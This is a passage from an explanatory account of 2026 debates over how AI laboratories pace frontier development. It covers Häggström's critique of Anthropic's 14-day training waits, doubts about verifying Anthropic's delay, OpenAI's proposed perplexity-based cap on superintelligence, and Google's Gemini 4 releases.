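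Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than slow down. He now supposed that once AI could improve itself, it might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, far less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would come close, adding about 12 to 18 months. Even that is an upper limit on the delay, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

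Outsiders also have trouble checking what Anthropic did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month". Anthropic had kept releasing products, including two models ten days before its shares began trading. The disclosure to investors is some evidence that the delay was real, since false statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected to the larger strategy, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race when it races towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and that it could set a good example from second place.

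OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and requiring evidence of sufficient safeguards at each new threshold. It said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), and that shared standards would protect cautious laboratories from falling behind. It suggested perplexity as the main measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text and is closely related to the loss in the scaling laws. But OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and the proposal does not specify who would check compliance, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted.

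By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic planned to start pretraining its next model in January, or later if it was not yet satisfied with its safety work.
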